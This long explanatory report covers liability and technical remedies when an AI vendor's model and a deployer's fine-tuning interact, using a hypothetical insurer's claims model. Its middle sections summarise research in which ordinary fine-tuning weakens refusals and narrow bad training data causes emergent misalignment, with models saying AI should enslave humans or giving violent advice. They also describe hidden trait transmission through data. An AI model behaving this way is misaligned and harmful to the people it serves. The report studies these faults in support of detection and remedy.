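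Customers had good reasons to refuse to let vendors store their data. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and audit that company. Some rules restrict who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports, regardless of what the vendor promises. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that attackers can steal stored data and courts can demand it. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. The company said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their logs.

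Both vendors have responded with systems that keep the data under the customer's control. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which began rolling out this autumn, lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the logs for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer then has to find staff to handle them. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* cautions that the vendor's software still has to read the data, even if its employees can't.

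Neither system checks for wrongful denials. An insurer that adopts one may get better warning of a stolen password, but its vendor will learn nothing more about the model's mistakes on claims.

Ordinary 30-day logs wouldn't be much better for slow faults. The insurer needed 49 days of random reviews to detect the rise in wrongful denials. By then the vendor would have deleted every conversation from before the change and from the first 19 days after it, so it couldn't compare conversations from before and after. The insurer should therefore keep its own logs, matched to reviews and appeals, for as long as the law allows.

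The insurer can then send the vendor failing cases without handing over any real claimant's file. Staff could replace the names, dates and injuries in the 57 claims the model has started getting wrong with invented ones, and run each rewritten claim several times to rule out random errors. If the model still denies them, the vendor can use them to reproduce the fault. If it doesn't, the fault may depend on details the insurer can't share, and the vendor would need a way to work on the claims where they are stored, such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place.

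## Who caused the drift when the deployer has fine-tuned the model?

A vendor that can reproduce a fault may still deny causing it. If the deployer has fine-tuned the model, the vendor can blame the deployer's training examples, and the deployer can blame the vendor's model. Both may be partly right, because examples that do little harm to one model can do a lot to another. The two sides can often measure what each change did alone and what both did together, but they can't determine from those measurements how to divide the joint effect.

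### What an adapter changes

Suppose the insurer wants a model to answer claimants' questions in the company's style. It uploads a few thousand past questions with good answers, and the vendor runs the training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, explain that the customer of such a service gets an address for calling the new model but no access to its weights. When they used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the data.

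A common way to do the training is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves an original grid as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + BA

W is the original grid, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the grid that the fine-tuned model uses. The adapter consists of two grids, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so their product is the same size as W. The number r, called the rank, is small. If W has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns and r is 4, W holds about 151 million weights, while the adapter holds about 98,000.

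B starts at zero, so the fine-tuned model starts identical to the base model, and training adjusts only B and A. With this method, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A vendor can therefore keep one copy of the base model and a small adapter for each customer. Subtracting BA from the fine-tuned weights restores the original weights.

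A small adapter file can still have wide effects, because the model applies the adapter to every request, including requests on subjects that the insurer's examples never mentioned. The adapter's effect also depends on the base model, because later layers process the combined output of the vendor's weights, W, and the adapter's weights, BA. If the vendor changes W, the same adapter can have a different effect.

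### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a customer could damage a model's safety training by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, both now obsolete, on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 requests that the vendors' usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the replies for harm from 1 to 5.

One pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's share from 0.3% to 16.1%. The Dolly dataset had slightly smaller effects. The researchers suggest that the models may have lost some of the effects of their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Gentler training settings generally did less damage to Llama 2. If the insurer's assistant refuses less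 reliably, it could help a claimant invent evidence.

Newer models still have this problem, although its size varies a lot. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained models on maths, medical and general instruction data. Standard adapters did slightly better at each task than a method designed to protect refusals, but weakened refusals much more. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with versions that a third party had fine-tuned for medicine. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85.

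Medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved consistently in one family of medical models, UltraMedical, and got worse in three others. In a fifth, the effect depended on the model's size. A vendor therefore can't assume that a customer's fine-tuning caused a fault just because fine-tuning often does, but the deployer's training examples may have made the model less safe even if they look harmless.

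Small choices in an experiment can also change the answer. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning set-up. In a later paper from the same group, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently, and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Their conclusions about fine-tuning could change with the choice of test or judge.

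### Emergent misalignment

More surprisingly, training data that is bad in one narrow way can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to answer unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans and by giving violent or illegal advice. The researchers, who first reported this in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

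On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. The researchers ran three controls to find out which part of the training mattered:

- They trained models in much the same way on secure code.
- They trained models to stop refusing harmful requests.
- They used the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class about security.

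None of these controls produced similar misalignment. The last control is the most informative because the answers were the same and only the requests differed. The researchers hypothesize that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its content. A deployer that trains a model to produce bad answers for a good reason, such as a quiz for new staff, should therefore state the reason in the training prompts.

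The 20% figure probably overstates how often a typical question would reveal the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked its eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Betley and colleagues also got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted like the training data, so a deployer should run its tests in the format its system uses.

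### When it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 model, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in one run but not the other. Training on bad medical advice had a far worse effect, misaligning all 12 models they tried it on. In both experiments, larger models tended to become more misaligned.

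Bad advice in other fields, including law, personal finance and car maintenance, had the same effect in an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

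These shares are reassuring for the insurer, because if 2% or 3% of its training answers are wrong, the model is more likely to copy those errors than to become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues also found that real human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But they warn that smaller shares of bad data may still be unsafe. When only 5% of the data was bad, a pattern inside the model that they associate with a "toxic persona" grew stronger, even though their tests found no misaligned answers at that level.

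A deployer can't rule out every problem by reading the training examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training a model on number sequences generated by a misaligned GPT-4.1 could make it misaligned too, even after researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A deployer that uses a model to write its training examples should therefore record which model wrote them.

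Drift depends on the base model as well as the examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to partly predict its scores on those questions afterwards. This supports a deployer's claim that the vendor's model was already prone to the fault, but it doesn't rule out the deployer's examples as a cause, since they were still needed to bring the fault out.

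One overall score can also hide what went wrong. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could have very different faults. An insurer would care much more about discrimination than about talk of world domination, so it should measure the behaviours that could hurt its claimants.

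### Stopping early

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training earlier prevents emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through training and found that its coding skill kept improving after misalignment began. They doubted that a simple fix such as early stopping would work.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every five training steps. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill, but they could never do this with bad medical advice. Their evidence covers more models, but they counted a copy as safe if it showed no statistically significant decline, which could miss a small one. Early stopping seems worth trying when the training task is very different from the behaviour at risk, but a poor substitute for checking the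 answers in the training data.

A customer fine-tuning a closed model may not be able to stop training at the right moment. OpenAI has offered a saved copy of the model after each full pass through the data, but Schreiber and Goldstein trained for only one pass, so the first copy would have come too late. With GPT-4o, they instead cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

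### What undoes the damage

The surest way for the deployer to undo an adapter's effects is to stop using it and call the base model instead, if the vendor still serves that model. The deployer then loses whatever the adapter did well, so the insurer would have to use the prompt to restore its house style.

Retraining can keep more of the benefit. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples per step. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

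Quick recoveries deserve some suspicion. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to repair a model almost at once, but the effect came largely from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A deployer should therefore repeat its tests after any later training, although the result doesn't refute the OpenAI study.

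A deployer can also add examples of safe refusals to the training data beforehand. When Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples cut the share of worst-scoring replies from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. The rate was still about four times the original 5.5%, and the largest set worked no better than the smallest.

People with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting individual internal features while the model runs. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used this method to bring misalignment in four open models back to near-normal rates.

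| Remedy | Best result reported | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the adapter | Behaviour returns to the base model's | Deployer or vendor, while the vendor still serves the base |
| Retrain on good examples | 0.1% of answers misaligned | Deployer supplies examples, vendor runs the training |
| Mix safety examples into the training data | Worst-scoring replies 19.7% instead of 31.8% | Either can add them, vendor runs the training |
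| Lower the learning rate | 76.5% of misalignment removed | Deployer if the platform allows it, otherwise vendor |
| Adjust internal features | Near the original rate | Whoever holds the weights |

Most of these remedies depend on the vendor continuing to offer training. Once OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning in January, a customer that finds a fault in its adapter will have to go back to the base model or work around the fault.

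### Dividing five percentage points

Suppose the insurer has been using its adapter for months when the vendor updates the base model and keeps applying the same adapter to it. Bad answers rise. The insurer tests every combination of the two changes on the same questions, with these invented results:

| | Without the adapter | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 1% | 2% |
| New base model | 1.5% | 6% |

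The two changes together have added 5 percentage points. The vendor can accurately say that its update adds only half a point for customers without an adapter, and conclude that the insurer's training must have caused the rest. The insurer can answer, also accurately, that its adapter was adding only one point until the update added four more.

They differ because of the order in which each side counts the changes. If the update comes first, it adds 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points and the adapter adds 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. If the adapter comes first, it adds 2 − 1 = 1 point and the update adds 6 − 2 = 4. Averaging the two orders gives

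vendor's update: (0.5 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.25 points

adapter: (4.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.75 points

The update alone adds 0.5 points of harm, and the adapter alone adds 1. The remaining 3.5 points are interaction, meaning harm that appears only when both changes are present. Averaging assigns half of the interaction, 1.75 points, to each side, for totals of 2.25 points for the update and 2.75 for the adapter. The adapter's share is slightly larger, but most of each share comes from the equal split, which the test results don't require.

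| Rule for dividing the rise | Vendor's update | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Count the update first | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Count the adapter first | 4 | 1 |
| Average the two orders | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Divide the interaction in proportion to the separate effects | 1.67 | 3.33 |

A court might instead ask what would have happened without each change. Without the update, the rate would have been 2%, so the update made a difference of 4 points. Without the adapter, it would have been 1.5%, a difference of 4.5 points. These differences add up to 8.5 points, although the rate rose by 5, because each includes the whole interaction between the update and the adapter.

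### Extended Shapley

The averaging rule comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, adapted it to divide credit or blame between a learning algorithm and its training data. They call the result Extended Shapley. The algorithm's share is

share = sum over every subset S of [s! × (n − s)! ÷ (n + 1)!] × [v(new, S) − v(old, S)]

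Here n is the number of training examples, S is any subset of them, and s is the number of examples in S. The terms v(new, S) and v(old, S) are the results of training the new algorithm and a baseline algorithm on S. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to that number, and 0! is 1. The formula compares the two algorithms on every possible subset and gives each subset size the same total weight.

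If the insurer's whole training set counts as one example, there are only two subsets, the empty set and the full set, and each gets a weight of one half. The update's share is then ½ × (1.5 − 1) + ½ × (6 − 2) = 2.25 points, as before. This case doesn't fit the paper exactly, because the paper assumes that an algorithm with no training data scores zero, whereas a base model gives some bad answers even without the insurer's data. The calculation still works as an ordinary Shapley division of the rise above 1%.

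Yona and colleagues prove that only their rule meets five conditions. Among other things, the shares must add up to the total, a contributor that never changes the result must get nothing, and data and an algorithm with identical effects must get identical shares. These conditions are sensible, but they are choices about fairness. An insurer and a vendor could reasonably decide that whoever made the latest change should test it against existing adapters and be responsible for the whole interaction.

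The choice of baseline matters just as much. In one of the paper's experiments, a system that classified people's gender from photographs was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for black women. Extended Shapley assigned 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and the rest to the unbalanced training data. But the baseline was a perfectly equal classifier, which could be one that gives everybody the same answer. A vendor would object to being compared with such a useless model. In the insurer's dispute, the natural baseline is the old base model, because the dispute is about what changed.

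Another of the paper's examples shows how a more capable model can get more of the blame. Some of the training data was mislabelled. A simple method couldn't fit the errors and scored 100% on correctly labelled cases, while a more flexible method learned them and scored 80%. Extended Shapley gave the flexible method only part of the blame for the difference. A vendor's new model might similarly be better at learning an insurer's mistakes, so the update would help customers with clean data but cause problems for the insurer.

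### The tests and records an attribution needs

The four-way comparison is useful whichever rule the parties choose, but it needs enough cases. With 200 questions for each combination, the 95% margin of error on the 3.5-point interaction would be about ±4.4 points, so the interaction might not exist. With 1,000 questions for each, the margin would be about ±2 points. The vendor's averaged share would then be 2.25 points, ±1 or so, while the choice of rule could move it anywhere from 0.5 to 4 points. Beyond 1,000 questions per combination, agreeing on a rule would do more to settle the dispute than further testing.

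The deployer can run all four tests itself if the vendor offers both base models, with and without the adapter, but only until the old model is shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets the same shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions. After such a date, only a vendor that has kept the old weights can fill in the top row of the table. The insurer should therefore test the old base model, with and without the adapter, and save the results before the shutdown.

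The vendor often can't put an old adapter on a new model, so the deployer has to train a new adapter on the same examples. The comparison then tests the examples and the training process together. Results can vary between runs, as they did for three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, so the vendor should repeat the training a few times before anyone blames the examples.

A control adapter would help separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Domingues and colleagues trained most of their models a second time on the same prompts, with good answers in place of bad ones, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. The insurer could have its staff correct the answers in its training set and ask the vendor to train a control on the corrected set. If the fault disappeared, the original answers would be the likely cause. If it remained, the parties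 should look at the prompts, the training settings and the base model. They should also check whether the model had become less competent, which Domingues and colleagues measure separately.

For these tests, the deployer needs the saved prompts and test results it uses to detect drift, and the exact training examples, with the source of each answer and any corrections. Its test set should include subjects outside the training data.

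Besides its log of changes, the vendor needs to keep the old base model, the adapter, any copies saved during training, and the training settings, including the random seed. If it can compare the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning, as OpenAI's researchers did, it should share the result, since the deployer cannot check it from outside.

None of this settles who should pay. Qi and colleagues thought it unclear whether anybody would be liable under the law at the time, and noted that fine-tuning might break the causal link to the original developer. The EU's one-third guideline doesn't settle it either, because it is based only on computing power. The parties would do better to write a rule for interactions into their contract before either knows which side it will favour.

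In the meantime, the insurer can switch off the adapter, which would cut bad answers from 6% to 1.5% the same day. Keeping the adapter and going back to the old base model would cut them only to 2%.

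## Can the data and the weights be combined without either side handing them over?

An insurer that has traced a fault to the vendor's weights still needs it repaired. The claims that would help are confidential, and the vendor won't give away its weights. Several techniques let the two sides train or test a model together anyway. Some companies use them, but the most common one requires the vendor to share the model, and none determines who controls the result.

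### Federated averaging

In federated learning, the data stays where it is and the model travels. Google researchers developed it for phones, whose owners' messages would help to train a keyboard but are too private to collect. The standard method, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each round has four steps:

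1. A central server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back its new weights but none of its data.
4. The server averages the weights, and the result is the new shared model.

Participants with more data count for more in the average:

new weight = sum over all participants of (nₖ ÷ n) × wₖ

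Here wₖ is participant k's version of the weight, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples.

Suppose three insurers train the same claims model on 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 reviewed cases. For one particular weight, insurer A's training produces a change of +0.10, insurer B's a change of +0.02, and insurer C's a change of −0.01. The average change is

(1,000 × 0.10 + 3,000 × 0.02 − 6,000 × 0.01) ÷ 10,000 = (100 + 60 − 60) ÷ 10,000 = +0.01.

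Although Insurer C supplied 60% of the cases and its training lowered the weight, the weight in the shared model still goes up. The server does the same calculation for every other weight, and a large model has billions of them.

Averaging two models' weights can easily produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The averaged network performed badly if the two had started from different random weights, but better than either network alone if they had started from the same ones. Federated averaging relies on this by starting every participant from the same model in each round.

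Changes to the weights can still reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues note that a change to a simple word-counting model can reveal exactly which words somebody typed. A change produced by training on a few injury claims might similarly reveal something about the claimants.

### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a practical way for a server to learn the total of all the participants' updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server adds up the updates.

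In the example, each insurer first multiplies its change by its number of cases, which gives 100, 60 and −60. The masks here are invented.

| Insurer | True value | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +730 | −215 | | 615 |
| B | 60 | −730 | | +402 | −268 |
| C | −60 | | +215 | −402 | −247 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

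The server divides the total by 10,000 and gets +0.01, as before. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so a masked value on its own looks random.

If insurer B lost its connection halfway through, its masks would not cancel. Participants therefore split their secret keys into pieces and give the pieces to one another, so that a large enough group can reconstruct the masks of anyone who drops out. *SAFELearning* (2021) explains that each participant also adds a second mask, which protects its update if it arrives after the others have reconstructed its key.

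This privacy adds fairly little overhead. With 1,024 participants each sending about a million numbers, Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol sent 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates openly. The original design's overhead becomes large with many participants because each participant shares a mask with every other. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a successor, SecAgg+, in which each participant shares masks with only a few neighbours.

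However, the masks protect an insurer's update only by hiding it among others. If A and B told the vendor their values, the vendor could subtract them from the total and work out C's. An insurer that trained alone with its vendor would have nobody to share a mask with, and the total would be its own update. Secure aggregation therefore can't help with a fault that affects only one insurer. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in bulk, is also likely to miss such a fault.

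### Who moved the average

The masks also hide information the vendor has good reason to want. In the example, B and C cancelled each other out, so the whole change of +0.01 came from A, the smallest of the three participants. A may have learnt something useful about roof claims from a hailstorm, its reviewers may have mislabelled a batch of files, or somebody may have tampered with its data. The vendor sees only +0.01 and can't tell that one participant's update was much larger than the others. If the new model then starts denying valid claims, nobody can trace the fault to A from the server's records.

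*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) says that stronger privacy often removes the information needed to filter out bad updates. *SAFELearning* points out that the server may also have no data of its own for testing the merged model.

One response is to limit how far any participant can change the model. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) requires each participant to prove that its update lies within an agreed range, without revealing the update. The system needs three rounds of messages to compute each total, whereas the best earlier system needed 9 to 13 with 1,000 participants. If the insurers capped changes at 0.05, the system would exclude A's +0.10, and the average change would fall to zero. But a dishonest A could send +0.05 instead and still move the average to +0.005. The cap also can't distinguish a change caused by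 a tampered file from one caused by a hailstorm, so it might exclude the one insurer with new information.

Armadillo is better suited to a large number of participants than to a small group of companies. Ma and colleagues set their parameters on the assumption that at most 5% of participants are corrupt, but if one of three insurers is corrupt, the share is 33%.

Another approach, group testing, uses the totals for overlapping groups to find which groups contain a bad participant. For the three insurers, the totals are 160 for A and B, 40 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. These totals suggest that A is the bad participant, but they also let anyone calculate all three insurers' values exactly. With hundreds of participants and larger groups, the totals would reveal much less about each participant.

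*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) doesn't need individual updates. Participants test the merged model on their own data and report how well it performs. The server then adjusts the reputations of those who trained in the previous round and picks the participants with the best reputations for the next one. The method depends on honest reports. An insurer with unusual but correctly labelled claims could also lose influence because its updates don't help the other participants.

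The most promising idea for accountability may be the cryptographic commitment, which hides a number but prevents the sender from changing it afterwards. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), participants submit a commitment for every number in their updates and for the update's original size. A contract between insurers could also require them to reveal these values to an independent auditor if the shared model later went wrong. The updates would stay private unless there was a dispute, and A couldn't replace its +0.10 with a more innocent-looking number.

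### Debugging data that nobody may read

Engineers usually start debugging by looking at examples, which they can't do if the data never leaves its owner. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) proposes using synthetic examples instead. Engineers select the kind of data they would want to inspect, such as misclassified cases, and use federated learning to train a second model that generates similar examples. They add random noise during training to provide differential privacy.

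The researchers, who worked at Google, tried this on two bugs they introduced themselves. The first imitated a fault in a phone keyboard. In 10% of sentences, the software wrongly joined the first two words, so "Good day" became a single unknown word. Engineers would notice a rise in unknown words but not know the cause. The researchers trained a model on the unknown words alone, using posts from the programming site Stack Overflow as stand-ins for private messages. Before the bug, the model's most likely words were programming terms such as "regex". With the bug, the top two were "i have" and "i am", and the spaces in them showed that the software was joining separate words.

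The second bug was in an imaginary banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. On half of the phones, the app swapped light and dark before passing the image on. The researchers trained one image generator on users for whom the app worked well and another on users for whom it worked badly. The generated characters were blurry, but comparing the two sets made the inversion obvious.

Privacy was harder to achieve. Under differential privacy, leaving one person out can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about e^ε, where ε is a setting. The keyboard experiment had 342,477 users and an ε of 9.22, which allows a factor of about 10,000. The cheque experiment had only 3,400 users and offered practically no protection. The researchers calculated that having 2 million users would lower ε to between 1.48 and 2.38, a factor of 4 to 11.

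The insurer would struggle to reach such numbers. If its injury claims now have an error rate of 14%, its 200 daily reviews would find only about 42 wrongly denied injury claims in a month. A generator trained on 42 claims would either learn almost nothing because of the noise or repeat the claims. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledged that the method needed more work for bugs that affect only a small amount of data. The insurer could instead compare all denied injury claims from before and after the change. That would provide more training data, but most of those denials would be correct.

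*Vision Paper* (2026), on decentralised training of language models, cites Popri, a 2025 method that uses preferences to improve private synthetic data. For a single insurer with a few dozen bad claims, though, it is probably still simpler and safer to have staff rewrite them with invented names and injuries.

### Keeping the weights private too

All these methods protect the participants' data, but the vendor also needs to keep its weights secret. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) points out that in ordinary federated learning, every participant holds a copy of the entire model. That is fine if the weights are already public, but a vendor that rents out a closed model would be giving its main asset to every customer.

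Xiao and colleagues' alternative gives the customer a deliberately poor copy. It works as follows:

1. The vendor separates the model's outer layers, typically the first two and the last two, from the middle ones.
2. It shrinks the middle by leaving out some of the layers. If it has the computing power, it also trains the remaining ones to imitate the full set. The result is called an emulator.
3. The deployer receives the outer layers and the emulator, and trains only the outer layers on its own data.
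4. The deployer returns the outer layers, and the vendor fits them around the original middle.

(Xiao and colleagues call the outer layers an "adapter", but they are part of the original model and not extra weights added to it.)

The emulator has to resemble the real middle layers closely enough to guide the training correctly, but not so closely that the deployer can keep it and stop paying the vendor. The table gives average accuracy on the paper's eight question-answering tests.

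| Model | Before training | Deployer's poor copy after training | Vendor's full model with the returned layers | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41.9% | 45.4% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | 42.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 48.5% | 35.6% | 53.0% | Not tested |

For the two smaller models, offsite-tuning achieved most of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning. The loss was larger than average on the WebQuestions test, where GPT-2 XL scored 19.9% with offsite-tuning and 26.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. All three models are tiny and very old by today's standards.

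The weights are less private than the table suggests. Xiao and colleagues didn't have the computing power to retrain the emulator for OPT-6.7B, so they built it from 18 of the model's 28 middle layers. With the four outer layers, a customer would have received 22 of the model's 32 original layers. They say they have not fully shown that the method doesn't leak information about the model or the data, and they call for research into whether an attacker could reconstruct either. They also warn that an emulator for a model the size of GPT-3 would still be huge.

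An insurer using offsite-tuning also has to train the outer layers without seeing how the finished model behaves, so it must choose the version that works best with the emulator. It can test the finished model only after the vendor has assembled it. If it then uses that model through the vendor's API, the vendor receives the insurer's claims anyway, because offsite-tuning protects data only during training.

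### Protected hardware

The two sides can put all the weights and all the data in a machine that neither can look inside, instead of dividing the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel and Nvidia chips can keep weights and data encrypted in memory and on the connections between chips. The machine's operator can run the program but can't read or alter what it processes.

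Such chips can also produce a signed record of the program they are running. The vendor and the insurer would agree on a program, check that record, and only then release the keys to the weights and the claims. Only the agreed output would leave the machine.

Running a model this way is no longer slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that an Nvidia H100 processed 4% to 8% less text per second, and the loss shrank with larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable performance gap, although the larger of the two models tested could handle fewer simultaneous requests with protection than without it. On the newer Blackwell chips, changes to software and settings removed most of the performance loss.

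These results make protected hardware attractive for diagnosis, which requires running the model but not training it. Suppose the insurer has 57 claims that the model has started getting wrong. The agreed program could run them through the old and new versions of the model, with the vendor's filter on and off, ten times each, for a total of only 2,280 replies. The program would then release four error rates and delete the rest. If the errors disappeared whenever the filter was off, both sides would know that the filter was the cause, and the vendor wouldn't have read any of the claims. As with escrow, the vendor would have to include its filters and other serving software along with the weights.

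Retraining all of a large model's weights inside a protected CPU takes too much computation to be practical, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). The paper describes a system called PriPTune that trains only a small adapter and splits the work between protected processors and ordinary GPUs.

The hardware protects the data and the weights while the program runs, but it doesn't protect the program's output. An adapter trained on real claims may have memorised some of them, so the insurer should be careful about who receives it. Both sides also have to trust the chip makers and check that the agreed program doesn't release more than it should. *LLMs in Cloud* warns of hidden weaknesses in software built to serve language models quickly.

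### From language models to drug discovery

Some researchers use federated learning for alignment, which here means training a language model to give answers people prefer. An insurer already has suitable data, because each denial its reviewers overturn provides a worse and a better answer to the same claim. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) reviews methods that learn from such preferences without collecting them in one place. It finds that these methods often need a lot of computing and communication, and work much worse when participants have different preferences.

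A denial that is correct under insurer A's policy may be wrong under insurer C's, so training one model on both companies' preferences could make it worse for each. One earlier method in that review groups participants with similar preferences. *Vision Paper* also lists FedPDPO, a 2026 method that produces personalised models.

Hospitals are starting to try federated fine-tuning. The National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the US institute tested its network's connections with three cancer centres in 2025. In 2026 it is funding four centres to combine adapters that each centre has trained on its own data. Every centre still needs access to the base model.

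The most impressive results come from AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, drug companies that jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3. This public model predicts how proteins and potential drugs fit together instead of producing text. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported on the partnership in October 2025. Apheris, which runs the firms' network, published the results in *AlphaFold is running out of data*. The firms trained the model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. The share of high-quality predictions of how molecules meet rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of drug molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The joint model also beat every model trained on one firm's data alone, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*.

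The joint training run took a lot of organising. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a run of almost a month on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 16 for each firm. In every round, the firms had to wait for the slowest one, so a delay of 24 seconds per round would add 40 minutes over 100 rounds. The firms also had to agree on a data format and find errors without looking at one another's files. Each checked its own data locally, and they settled discrepancies through technical discussions and joint tests.

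The five firms were partners who all received the model, so the project didn't have to protect its weights from them. Eli Lilly's TuneLab is closer to the relationship between a vendor and its customers. Lilly gives selected biotech companies free access to models trained on its own research data, and in return they help improve the models through federated learning. *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the biotechs run the models on their own infrastructure and share only model updates. Lilly says this avoids directly exposing either side's data. TuneLab is now in its second version, in which Tamarind Bio serves models to each company in a private area of its platform, while another firm, Rhino, still runs the federated learning.

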